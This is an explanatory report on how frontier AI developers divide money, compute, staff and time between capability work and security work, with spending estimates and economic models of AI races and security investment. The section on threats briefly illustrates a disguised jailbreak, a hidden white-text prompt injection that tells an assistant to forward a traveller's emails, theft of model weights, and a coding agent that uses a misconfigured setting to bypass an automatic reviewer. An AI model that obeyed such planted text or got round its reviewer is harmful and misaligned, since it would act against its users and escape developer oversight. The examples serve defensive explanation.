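# How frontier AI developers divide effort between capability and security

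## What is being divided between capability work and security work?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. It can write, program, analyse images and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on a computer. A small number of companies build such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Part of their effort goes to capability work, the research, training and engineering that make a model able to do more. Another part goes to security work, which stops people from misusing, manipulating or stealing the model and keeps the model within the access its developer gave it. Both need the same engineers, chips and time before a launch, so every developer divides these between the two, whether or not it plans the split.

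### From training to release

Developers start by collecting and cleaning a very large amount of text, images and other data. They then train a neural network on it for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review for policymakers chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this pre-training. Pre-training produces a base model, whose broad knowledge is stored in learned numbers called weights. Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. This takes less computing power but a lot of human labour, and developers alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specification.

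Security work starts with the data, because developers can remove dangerous material before a model learns from it. Model weights are worth stealing as soon as they exist, and the UK government pointed out in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) that a thief might take a model before its developer had applied important safeguards. A model in training may also run code, so developers confine it to a sandbox, a computing environment with barriers between it and other systems. OpenAI trains its research models without live internet access and has teams of models try to break out, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, a news report of November 2026. The company has also argued, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier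 run of reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones.

The developer's own staff often use the model before anyone else does. Outsiders see little of this stage, yet the model may already have access to the internet and to company systems. Before staff use the model, OpenAI checks whether it behaves as intended and whether monitors would catch unsafe actions. Internal use also tests the model, sometimes better than the official tests do. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI reported that limited use by staff had exposed new types of failure that its pre-deployment evaluations had missed, and it paused access.

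Evaluations measure what a model can do, including harmful things. Red-teaming means attacking the system as an adversary would, for example by looking for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to give help its safeguards should refuse. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, compared twelve companies' published policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that developers typically schedule evaluations during training, before deployment and after deployment.

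The testers' findings shape the safeguards, which come in layers. Post-training makes the model refuse certain requests, a separate filter screens inputs and outputs, and monitors look for suspicious patterns over a longer stretch of use. This approach is called defence in depth. Its purpose, according to an update on safeguards from the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), is to limit the damage when any one layer fails.

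At launch, the developer decides who can use the model and how. It can keep the weights and offer access over the internet, or publish them for anyone to download, in which case its own filters and monitors don't cover the downloaded copies. It can also give some customers different access than others. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic exempts some trusted users from filters that apply to everyone else.

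After launch, security teams face real attackers rather than hired ones. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists automated detection, human review and investigations among the company's tools for this period. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) describes a cycle in which an attacker exploits a flaw, the developer patches it, and the patch introduces a subtler flaw.

These steps overlap in practice. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* groups them into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving from one stage to the next.

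### What security work protects against

The most familiar danger is misuse by users. For example, someone with an ordinary account might ask a model how to break into a hospital's computers and present the request as a training exercise for the hospital's technicians. If this gets the model to help, the user has found a jailbreak.

In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in material that the model will read, to make the model act against its user. Suppose a traveller asks an AI assistant to compare hotel prices, and one hotel's page contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to forward the traveller's recent emails to a stranger. The traveller can't see the text, but the assistant may treat it as one more instruction.

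Thieves could steal the model weights or the developer's secrets, such as its training methods. For example, an intruder could use an engineer's stolen password to log in and copy the weights to another machine. The intruder could then run the model without filters or monitoring and retrain it to stop refusing requests. For this reason, OpenAI encrypts unreleased weights, logs access to them and requires more than one person's approval.

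A model can take unauthorized actions without any attacker. For example, a coding agent (a model that works through a task step by step with tools) tries to run a command, and an automatic reviewer rejects it. The agent then finds a badly configured setting and uses it to bypass the reviewer. Nobody asked it to do this, and it may still finish the user's task, but it has exceeded the access its developer gave it.

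A failure in one of these areas can undo good work in another. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's jailbreak filters, and a prompt injection can trigger the kind of action that a sandbox is meant to contain.

### Security and safety

"Safety" is a broader term than "security", and people use it loosely. In 2023 the UK government defined it as "the prevention and mitigation of harms from AI", which covers both mistaken medical advice and stolen weights. The networking company Cisco observed in the *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) that researchers, policymakers and practitioners still define both terms inconsistently.

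Lin and colleagues propose separating safety from security by intent. Safety deals with unintended harm, and security deals with deliberate attack. In their example, noise on a line may garble a message, and a checksum, a short number computed from the text, will reveal the damage. A checksum is useless against a forger, who can alter the text and compute a new one, so the sender needs a code that depends on a secret key. Similarly, a self-driving car may be safe on the road but open to hackers, and a medical system may keep its data secure but give biased advice.

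In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI counts measures that "limit what AI systems can access or affect" as security. These include barriers against a model that oversteps its access with no attacker involved, which would be a safety problem by the test of intent. OpenAI's boundary is more useful for examining where effort goes, because keeping a model in takes the same kind of barriers, and the same skills to build them, as keeping intruders out.

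The loose vocabulary makes it hard to count security work. OpenAI's governance framework puts defences against misuse under "safety mitigations" and the protection of weights under "security risk management". A company's figure for safety may therefore include a good deal of security work along with much else, while its figure for security may leave out jailbreak defences altogether. One can't simply subtract one figure from the other, because safety and security depend on each other. Training a model to behave well achieves little if an attacker can switch that behaviour off. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi et al., 2024) argues that security is often a precondition for safety.

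### The five resources

Developers divide money, computing power, skilled people, calendar time, and the willingness to delay or restrict a product.

The most obvious resource is money. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that acquiring what is needed to develop a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Most of the other resources have a price, but the price doesn't capture everything, because chips used to monitor a model aren't available to train the next one. In August 2026, OpenAI estimated that its monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, or about one extra chip for every five, though this varied widely between workloads.

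People are scarcer than chips in one respect, because the same person may be needed for both capability and security work. When OpenAI's monitors detect a likely breach of a critical boundary, the alert goes to research staff as well as to the safety and security teams. The company expects them to pause the work unless they can establish within thirty minutes that it is a false alarm. Security work also takes calendar time. OpenAI wrote that raising the security of its research environments had required substantial engineering and had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

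A company's willingness to delay or restrict a product appears in no budget and costs nothing until the company acts on it. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, testified in the Musk v. Altman trial that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models"; the advocacy group Not For Private Gain (2026) cites this as limited evidence of working oversight. The other four resources depend heavily on this willingness. If no test result could change the launch date, even excellent testers with plenty of computing power can describe a product's risks but give the company little protection from them.

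### Rivals and complements

Developers cannot assign every hour of work to either capability or security, because some work serves both. Training a model to follow instructions is an example. A base model continues whatever text it receives, so it may respond to a question with more questions. Post-training makes it do what the user asked, which is most of what makes it a product. The same training run, on the same chips, also makes it obey the developer's limits, such as an order not to touch certain files, and that is security work by any reasonable definition.

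Work that raises capability and strengthens one defence can also weaken another. A model that follows instructions more readily may also follow those an attacker has planted in a web page, unless its training also covers whose instructions count. Lin and colleagues similarly expect an overly trusting model to be easier to manipulate by prompt injection.

Economists call activities rivals if they compete for the same resources, and complements if more of one makes the other more productive. Two activities can be both at once. Suppose a developer has ten units of effort to divide between capability and security, and its model's worth equals the units put into one multiplied by the units put into the other. The two are rivals because they draw on the same ten units. They are also complements, because an extra unit of either adds more worth when there is more of the other. With eight units on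 capability and two on security, the model is worth 16. Moving one unit from capability to security raises its worth to 21.

The best split in this toy case is five and five only because the formula treats capability and security alike, and nobody knows the real formula. If worth were instead capability to the power 0.9 times security to the power 0.1, the best split would be nine for capability and one for security, even though the two would still be complements.

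Security work and capability work can help each other. A good misuse filter lets a company sell a model that it would otherwise have to hold back, and so earn money from its capability work. A more capable model may also be better at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones. But Lin and colleagues note that heavy training against attacks may make a model less accurate on ordinary requests. In that case, security work reduces capability as well as competing with it for budget.

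### Capability thresholds

If the right split depends on the model, a developer needs a way to tell when its current split is no longer adequate. Developers usually use capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a developer's own policy requires stronger protection. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve policies it compared.

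OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of capability. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if, among other things, it can automate whole attacks against reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI must then have strong safeguards against misuse before releasing the model, and suitable security controls while developing it. A model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit zero-days (software flaws unknown to those who could fix them) in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only the goal. At that level, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, even if it never intends to release the model. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached Critical in 2026.

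Anthropic recommends a longer series of security levels for the industry as a whole. If a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic recommends defences against individuals, small teams and opportunistic thieves. If a model could substitute for the few specialists able to design new weapons of this kind, the defences should hold against well-funded groups. Once models can automate AI research itself, the defences should also hold against leading states and the developer's own insiders, including its chief executive.

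Protection needs to keep pace with a model's abilities, so it would be a mistake to check only whether the capability and security budgets are equal. The protection a model needs depends on what it can do and who would want to abuse it. A developer might devote a twentieth of its effort to security and be adequately protected, because its model could do little harm whoever used it. OpenAI described its own position in roughly those terms in 2025, writing that "our models' own limitations" had until then given it confidence that they were safe to deploy. Another developer might devote half and still have too little protection, if its model could break into well-defended systems and a patient attacker could get past its filters. A safeguard that was sufficient for last year's model can also be insufficient for this year's, even if the security budget hasn't been cut.

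Thresholds serve that purpose only as well as developers can measure a model's ability, and tests tend to underestimate it. A test shows only what the testers managed to get the model to do, and someone with better tools or more patience may get it to do more. OpenAI therefore treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. The UK government suggested adding lower buffer thresholds, so that a developer begins to build protection before its model reaches the level that requires it.

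## How much do developers put into each?

No leading developer publishes a budget that separates capability work from security work. Outsiders estimate the split from company accounts, job advertisements, staff lists, research papers and the occasional figure that a developer releases. Most of this evidence concerns safety rather than security, and the spending data do not list either one separately.

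### Money

The most detailed breakdown of spending comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry. It covers Anthropic and two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Both Chinese companies listed on the stock market in January 2026 and had to publish detailed accounts. For Anthropic, Epoch relied on reporting by The Information, a technology news outlet. Anthropic expected to lose $5.2 billion in 2025 on revenue of $4.5 billion, so Epoch inferred expenses of $9.7 billion. The Information put the cost of training models at $4.1 billion and the company's gross margin at 40%. That margin implies that inference, or running models for customers, cost the other 60% of revenue, which is $2.7 billion. The remaining $2.9 billion paid for staff and everything else.

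| Share of expenses | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing for research and development | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Inference | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, including other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other | (under staff) | 27% | 15% |

Epoch calls its estimates for Anthropic somewhat speculative, since second-hand reports leave the exact accounting unclear. A bigger difficulty for comparing security with capability is that security work has no row of its own, because it falls into every row. When engineers build a misuse filter, their salaries count as staff costs and the chips they use for experiments count as research. Once the filter screens customers' conversations, its running costs probably count as inference.

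Anthropic has since had to tell investors more, in the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) it filed in October to sell shares to the public. On the cover, the company explains that it is a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. This duty legally allows them to spend on security at the expense of profit, but it doesn't set an amount.

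Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, reported that the filing includes $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the company's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Neither figure is broken down into capability and security. Mowshowitz, who follows the AI companies closely, also thought that Anthropic was "downplaying their willingness to pay real costs for safety" to sound like a normal company. That is one reader's judgement, but a company does have reason to make its safety spending look small to investors and large to the safety researchers it wants to recruit.

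### Computing power

Anthropic has published one figure that comes close to an answer. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposes three things for developers to track, including how they allocate computing power. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its research and development computing between July 13 and 20, and that AI-driven research took about 12%. The two shares may overlap, since AI agents can also do safety research.

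The estimate covers a single week, and a large training run or a burst of testing before a launch could change it substantially. It also depends on what Anthropic chose to class as safety. It excludes work outside research and development, so it probably omits the filters that run on customers' conversations. Some security work uses hardly any computing power. For example, restricting who can log in to the machines that hold the weights takes engineers' time and inconveniences their colleagues, but needs very few chips.

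Anthropic chose to measure computing power because it is, in the company's words, "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). Chips are physical objects and their use leaves logs, so computing power is easier to audit than the share of researchers' time spent on safety. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data so that they can monitor such measures, but for now the 6% is the company's own estimate.

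A percentage of computing power also depends heavily on the total it is measured against. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares the cost of the final training runs that produced released models with total spending on research computing. OpenAI's final runs in 2024 cost about $500 million out of $5 billion, or roughly 10%. The share was about 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, with wide margins of error. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. If a developer with OpenAI's 2024 budget spent $100 million (an invented number) on computing for safety research, it could truthfully report that as 20% of the cost of its final training runs or 2% of its research computing. For the same reason, Anthropic's 6% can't be compared with OpenAI's 20% for monitoring.

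Articles and talks often quote a single ratio of capability spending to safety spending for the whole industry. Companies don't publish their total safety spending, so somebody has to guess it, and later articles repeat the guess without its assumptions. For example, someone could multiply Anthropic's 6% by the $4.1 billion that Epoch attributes to research computing and conclude that Anthropic spends about $250 million on safety. That figure would combine data from one week in 2026 with data from all of 2025, and it would leave out salaries. A ratio that can't be traced to a company's accounts or a stated method may be no more reliable, and readers can't check it.

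### OpenAI's promise of 20%

The best-known commitment was also a share of computing power. In July 2023, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team led by Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team aimed to work out within four years how to align AI systems much more intelligent than people, meaning how to make them pursue the goals their developers intend. OpenAI said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the effort.

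The last three words limit the promise to a fifth of the computing power that OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, not a fifth of whatever it would use later. Josh You (2026), in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, put the growth in OpenAI's computing spending at about threefold a year. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer has secured 100 units of computing, enough for one year, and promises 20 of them to a team over four years. If its use triples each year, it will use 100, 300, 900 and then 2,700 units, or 4,000 in total. The developer can keep its promise in full and still give the team only 0.5% of the computing it uses over the period.

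By most accounts OpenAI didn't deliver even the fixed quantity. Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and Leike wrote publicly that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Later that month Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune that the team's allocation had never come close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. His sources were about half a dozen people familiar with the team. Most spoke anonymously, and some may have had grievances, but their account fits what Leike said publicly, and OpenAI released no figures at the time to contradict it.

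OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it. The company told Bloomberg that it was integrating the group more deeply across its research to help meet its safety goals. Leike went to Anthropic to do similar work.

The episode is weak evidence about security spending, since alignment research is only partly security work, but it does show why a percentage makes a poor promise. OpenAI didn't say whether "secured" covered chips on order as well as chips in use, or how much the team would get in any one year, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the company was falling behind on its promise. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic has discussed reserving computing power for safety as one possible use of its new measurements. Such a reserve would be a stronger commitment than OpenAI's if Anthropic stated the total and the period and let an outsider check the logs.

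### Job openings

Companies say little about their budgets, but their job openings are public. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) categorizes the open roles at several leading developers in early March 2026. Sales and related roles were the largest category at both Anthropic and OpenAI, having grown over the previous year from 17% to 31% of openings at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. Research made up 12% of openings at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. Another 3% of OpenAI's openings were for designing its own chips.

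Much of the growth came from technical staff who help customers use AI. Their share of openings rose from 5% to 11% at Anthropic and from 11% to 17% at OpenAI. So the most visible shift in hiring was toward selling existing models, which is a third use of developers' money, separate from capability and security work.

Denain and Hutcheson didn't report a share for safety or security, and readers can't infer one from their categories, because a research vacancy might be for someone who trains larger models or for someone who studies jailbreaks. They also warn that a vacancy describes a job the company hopes to fill. A team with twenty openings may be large and growing, or may not exist yet, and one advertisement may lead to ten hires or none.

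80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit, comes closer with a job board that lists 39 open roles in safety, policy and security at Anthropic and 28 at Google DeepMind. But it selects which jobs to list, and it groups policy roles with safety and security ones. Axios' *Help wanted* (2026), a July news report, described AI companies as looking to strengthen their safety teams and cited an OpenAI post for a researcher in biological and chemical risks at a base salary of $295,000 to $445,000. In a count of vacancies, that post has the same weight as a junior sales job.

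Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* offers a daily archive of job postings at Anthropic and OpenAI. Someone could produce a better count by sorting these postings according to a published definition of security work and tracking the security share each month. This would still measure only hiring intentions, but they would be the relevant ones.

### Staff

Current employees are harder to count than vacancies. Olson (2026) suggested in a March Bloomberg opinion column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred people. She compared investment in safety roles to a rounding error beside spending on more powerful models. Olson describes her count as a rough estimate, as any outsider's count must be, because it depends on deciding which jobs qualify.

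Anthropic's Safeguards team does security work by any sensible definition, even though its members may never publish a paper on alignment and may have the same job titles as colleagues who work on capability. In a recruitment post, *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*, the team sought machine-learning engineers and scientists to prevent serious harm from its models' more dangerous abilities. It builds classifiers, which are small models that screen conversations for dangerous content, and runs them on every conversation with Claude 4 Opus.

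The effect on a headcount can be large. A hypothetical company with 1,000 technical staff, using invented numbers throughout, employs 40 alignment researchers, 80 engineers who build safeguards against misuse, and 60 information security staff who protect its networks and model weights. The other 820 mainly do other work, but each spends a tenth of their time on safety or security, such as testing their own code for weaknesses.

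| Who counts | Full-time equivalent | Share of technical staff |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment researchers | 40 | 4% |
| Safeguard engineers and information security staff | 140 | 14% |
| All three groups | 180 | 18% |
| All three groups, plus a tenth of everyone else's time | 262 | 26% |

A critic could report 4% and the company 26% for the same staff. The 14% figure comes closest to measuring security work, but it excludes any alignment researchers who study how to keep a model within its permitted access. Comparisons between companies are even less reliable, because if one company labels its safeguard engineers "safety" and another puts them in the product department, the second will seem to care less about safety even if its staff do the same work.

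Developers usually defend themselves with the argument in the last row of the table. OpenAI used a version of it to explain why it dissolved the Superalignment team, since a company that spreads safety across its research will have fewer people with "safety" in their titles. The argument has some merit, because a separate department couldn't easily take over the security side of post-training. But it is also very convenient for a company that wants to cut a team, because it implies that any headcount understates the effort, and outsiders can't check it. In the example, the total rises from 18% to 26% only because everyone else is assumed to spend a tenth of their time on safety. If a deadline cuts that to a fiftieth, the total falls to about 20% without anyone changing jobs. A developer that wanted outsiders to believe the higher figure could publish records of how its staff spend their time.

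### Publications

Anyone can count a developer's research output. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), an independent analyst collected 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind, published up to 2025. The analyst used a language model to estimate from each title the probability that the work concerned safety, capabilities or something else, then classified each item as safety or not and fitted a curve to each company's safety share over time.

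The trends don't match the companies' reputations. Anthropic presents itself as the safety-minded developer, but the share of its output that concerned safety clearly declined. OpenAI's share rose, and Google DeepMind's rose slightly. The analyst concluded that Anthropic's reputation is based mostly on its work from around 2023.

That conclusion is stronger than the method allows, as the analyst partly concedes. Anthropic may have kept up its safety research while its product teams began to publish more. If a company publishes ten safety papers a year and its other posts increase from ten to thirty, the safety share drops from 50% to 25% even though the safety researchers did the same amount of work. The method also gives a short announcement the same weight as a year's research, and classifies both by title. The three collections also differ, since papers in DeepMind's index are selected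 by different criteria from posts on a company's front page.

Publication counts also tend to understate security work. A team that finds a way to steal a company's model weights has good reason to tell only the colleagues who can fix the problem, and detailed accounts of how a filter works may help people get around it. A developer with excellent security may therefore publish little about it, whereas alignment researchers, like most academics, generally want others to read their work.

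### Trends and sufficiency

All these measures are more useful for following one company over time than for ranking several. If Anthropic repeated its July estimate every few months with the same definition of safety, a fall from 6% to 3% would be informative even to a reader who thought the definition too narrow. The growth in sales vacancies is convincing because Denain and Hutcheson compared each company with itself a year earlier.

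Even a reliable trend in safety's share of spending can mislead when total spending is growing fast. You reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of close to $40 billion, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. That is about a ninetyfold increase. If safety's share had halved over the same period, spending on safety would still have grown about forty-five times. Whether this counts as neglect depends on how much the need for protection grew, which the accounts don't cover.

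Some security needs don't grow with the budget. A company must control access to its weights whether it trains one model a year or ten, so the cost of doing this well may shrink as a share of spending while the protection stays as good. Engineers may also find a way to run the same filter on half the chips, which would make the company's security effort look smaller even though it had become more efficient. Conversely, a developer could double the number of people working on jailbreaks and report a higher share for security while its weights remained as easy to steal as before.

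Spending, hiring and headcounts measure what a developer puts into security. Whether that is enough depends on how well the defences withstand attack, and the only way to find out is to attack them.

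## Why might competition leave security short, and do safety pledges correct it?

A developer that spends an extra month hardening an AI model launches it a month later, and its rivals gain a month on it. If the developer launches early, it keeps all the extra revenue, while people outside the company bear part of the harm if the defences fail. These are separate reasons to expect too little security, and economists have a simple mathematical model of each. Neither gives the right security budget for a real company, but both show which facts would have to change before companies behaved differently.

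### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c, between zero and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete ones. The team with the highest c − s builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s, the winning team's own safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

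A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum μ measures how much skill matters. When μ is large, the most capable team usually wins anyway, so cutting corners gains a team little.

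Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team would gain by departing alone. The easiest case is one in which no team knows anybody's capability, even its own. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning rather than losing is worth s × e to it. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster. Teams keep cutting until the gain, ε × s × e/μ, equals the cost, ε/n. That gives

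s = μ / (e × n)

or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1.

With μ = 2 and e = 1, two teams choose complete safety (s = 1). Five teams each choose s = 0.4, so the race ends in disaster 60% of the time. A given cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by as much as it did with two teams, but each team now wins only a fifth of the time and so suffers from its own recklessness less often.

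The table applies the formulas for three states of knowledge, all with μ = 2, and gives the chance of disaster.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Knowing each other's positions makes the race more dangerous because teams can see when it is close. Suppose everyone can see that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. The runner-up could overtake by cutting its safety to just under s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety level, and would then get about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets s × (1 − e). The leader can therefore stay ahead only if its safety level is Δ/e or lower. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses 0.3 and accepts a 70% chance of disaster.

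More rivals usually raise the chance of disaster, but they can lower it when teams know only their own capability. In that case, only weak teams take big risks, and the best of five teams is rarely weak. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

In the race model, precautions never help a team win, but a misuse filter can let a company sell an AI model it would otherwise hold back. The race model also has only one race, with one prize, whereas AI developers release several models a year and keep competing after they fall behind.

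### Racing when firms can watch each other

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) replaces the single race with a model in which two profit-seeking firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment, while knowledge of safety advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms can sustain a safe pace without government involvement. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible, and each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

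Fudenberg and Koh reach nearly the opposite conclusion to Armstrong and colleagues about the effect of firms knowing each other's capabilities. In their model, firms find it harder to keep to a safe pace if each can temporarily hide its newest capabilities, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. The results differ because Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose only once and can use information only to see how close the race is, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms choose repeatedly and can also use it to catch cheating. Real developers choose repeatedly, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is probably the better guide, and it gives a reason against secrecy around models that companies use internally before release.

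In this model, firms consider a disaster only in terms of their own lost profits. A security failure that mainly hurts other people barely reduces those profits, so it falls in the low-risk region where firms race. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to support if firms gave any weight to losses to society.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants in a laboratory game adjusted to their opponent's previous choices and chose the unsafe option more readily when they were behind. The result fits the worry that the developer in second place will skip the most tests, though company boards may behave differently from volunteers in a stylised game.

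Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives illustrative figures for how much racing speeds up AI development. In his model, three developers divide their computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. When they race, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They would take 69 months if they all followed the rule on research's share of computing power that best served their joint interests.

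Gan took the 18 months and the accompanying 75% chance of catastrophe as inputs from a published scenario. He then set the strength of competition so that the developers would choose to race that fast. The comparison between remedies is more informative than either number. If a rule made every developer raise safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the risk would fall from 75% to 53.6%. With the common slower pace, it would fall to 4.1%. The catastrophe in Gan's model is loss of control over an AI system rather than theft or misuse, so these figures don't apply to security. But they show how a large increase in the safety share can reduce risk less than extra time does.

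### Making precautions cheaper

Competitive pressure against a precaution also depends on how much it reduces performance. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls this the safety-performance trade-off and recommends measuring it on realistic tasks. For example, an AI that reasons in readable text is easier to monitor, but keeping its reasoning readable may reduce its performance. The paper recommends improving the performance of safe designs so that developers give up less by choosing them, and it expresses hope that some designs will improve both safety and performance.

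If researchers found a way to halve the ground that a team loses for each unit of safety, its score in the race model would become c − s/2, and the equilibrium level of safety would double. With five teams, μ = 2, e = 1 and no knowledge of capabilities, safety would rise from 0.4 to 0.8 and the chance of disaster would fall from 60% to 20%, even though the teams would be as hostile as before.

Cheaper chips have no such reliable effect. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that their effect on safety depends on whether safety or performance improves faster with extra computing. In the paper's model, it is often better to subsidise the developer that cares less about disaster, because a developer that cares more will give up less of its safety to compete and so needs the help less.

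### How much security is worth buying

Even a company with no rivals would stop spending on security at some point. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked out where. They considered a firm that already has basic security and is thinking of adding more. Without the addition, an attack succeeds with probability v, the firm's vulnerability. If the firm spends a further z dollars, the probability falls to S(z, v). L is the loss from a successful attack multiplied by the chance that anyone attacks at all. The expected net benefit of spending z is

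[v − S(z, v)] × L − z

and the firm should keep spending until another dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss.

The answer depends on how quickly spending reduces vulnerability. Gordon and Loeb examined two families of formulas for S, namely v/(αz + 1)^β and v^(αz + 1), in which α and β measure how productive the spending is. They proved that for both, the best z is always below 1/e (about 37%) of the expected loss vL, where e is the mathematical constant 2.718, not enmity.

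Suppose an attack is certain, has a 50% chance of success and would cost the firm $100 million if it succeeded. The expected loss is $50 million, so the firm should spend at most about $18.4 million on security, and often much less. If β = 1 and spending $12.5 million would halve the chance of success, then $12.5 million is also the best amount to spend.

Now suppose the firm bears only a tenth of the loss. If someone jailbreaks its AI model and uses it to break into a hospital, for example, the hospital and its patients bear the rest. The firm's own expected loss is then $5 million, and the ceiling on its security spending drops to $1.84 million. Under the formula from the last example, the firm should spend nothing, because the first dollar would save it only 40 cents, even though that dollar would prevent four dollars of harm in total.

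Economists call harm of this kind an externality. The US Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) concluded that externalities may lead private companies to rationally underinvest in cybersecurity, so the shortfall would persist even if every manager understood the risks. The shortfall should be smaller for some kinds of security than for others. A developer has its own reason to guard its model's weights, because they are a valuable asset, but it has much less to lose when a customer uses the model against a stranger.

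The 37% limit applies only if the firm is risk-neutral, meaning it treats a 1% chance of losing $100 million like a certain loss of $1 million. The firm must also be able to add security in small steps without a large start-up cost. Most importantly for AI, Gordon and Loeb excluded catastrophic losses, so their limit can't justify a low budget for preventing harms such as the use of AI to help make biological weapons.

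Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, showed that the limit fails even for some ordinary losses. He found that for threats a firm can nearly or entirely remove by spending enough, the best amount to spend can approach 50% of the expected loss, or $25 million in the example. When he also relaxed a technical condition on the smoothness of S, it could approach 100%. Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues (2025), in *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks*, let attacks arrive in bursts. This might suit jailbreaks, because others can copy one as soon as it is published.

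In the second of Gordon and Loeb's families, very vulnerable systems are so expensive to protect that the best amount to spend is zero. A developer that thought jailbreaks were unstoppable could use this to justify spending its money elsewhere. Willemson argues that there is no reason to assume that either family describes a real system. The point about outsiders is more robust, because Gordon and Loeb showed that the best amount to spend rises with the loss the firm bears, whichever family applies.

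### Whether markets and governments reward security

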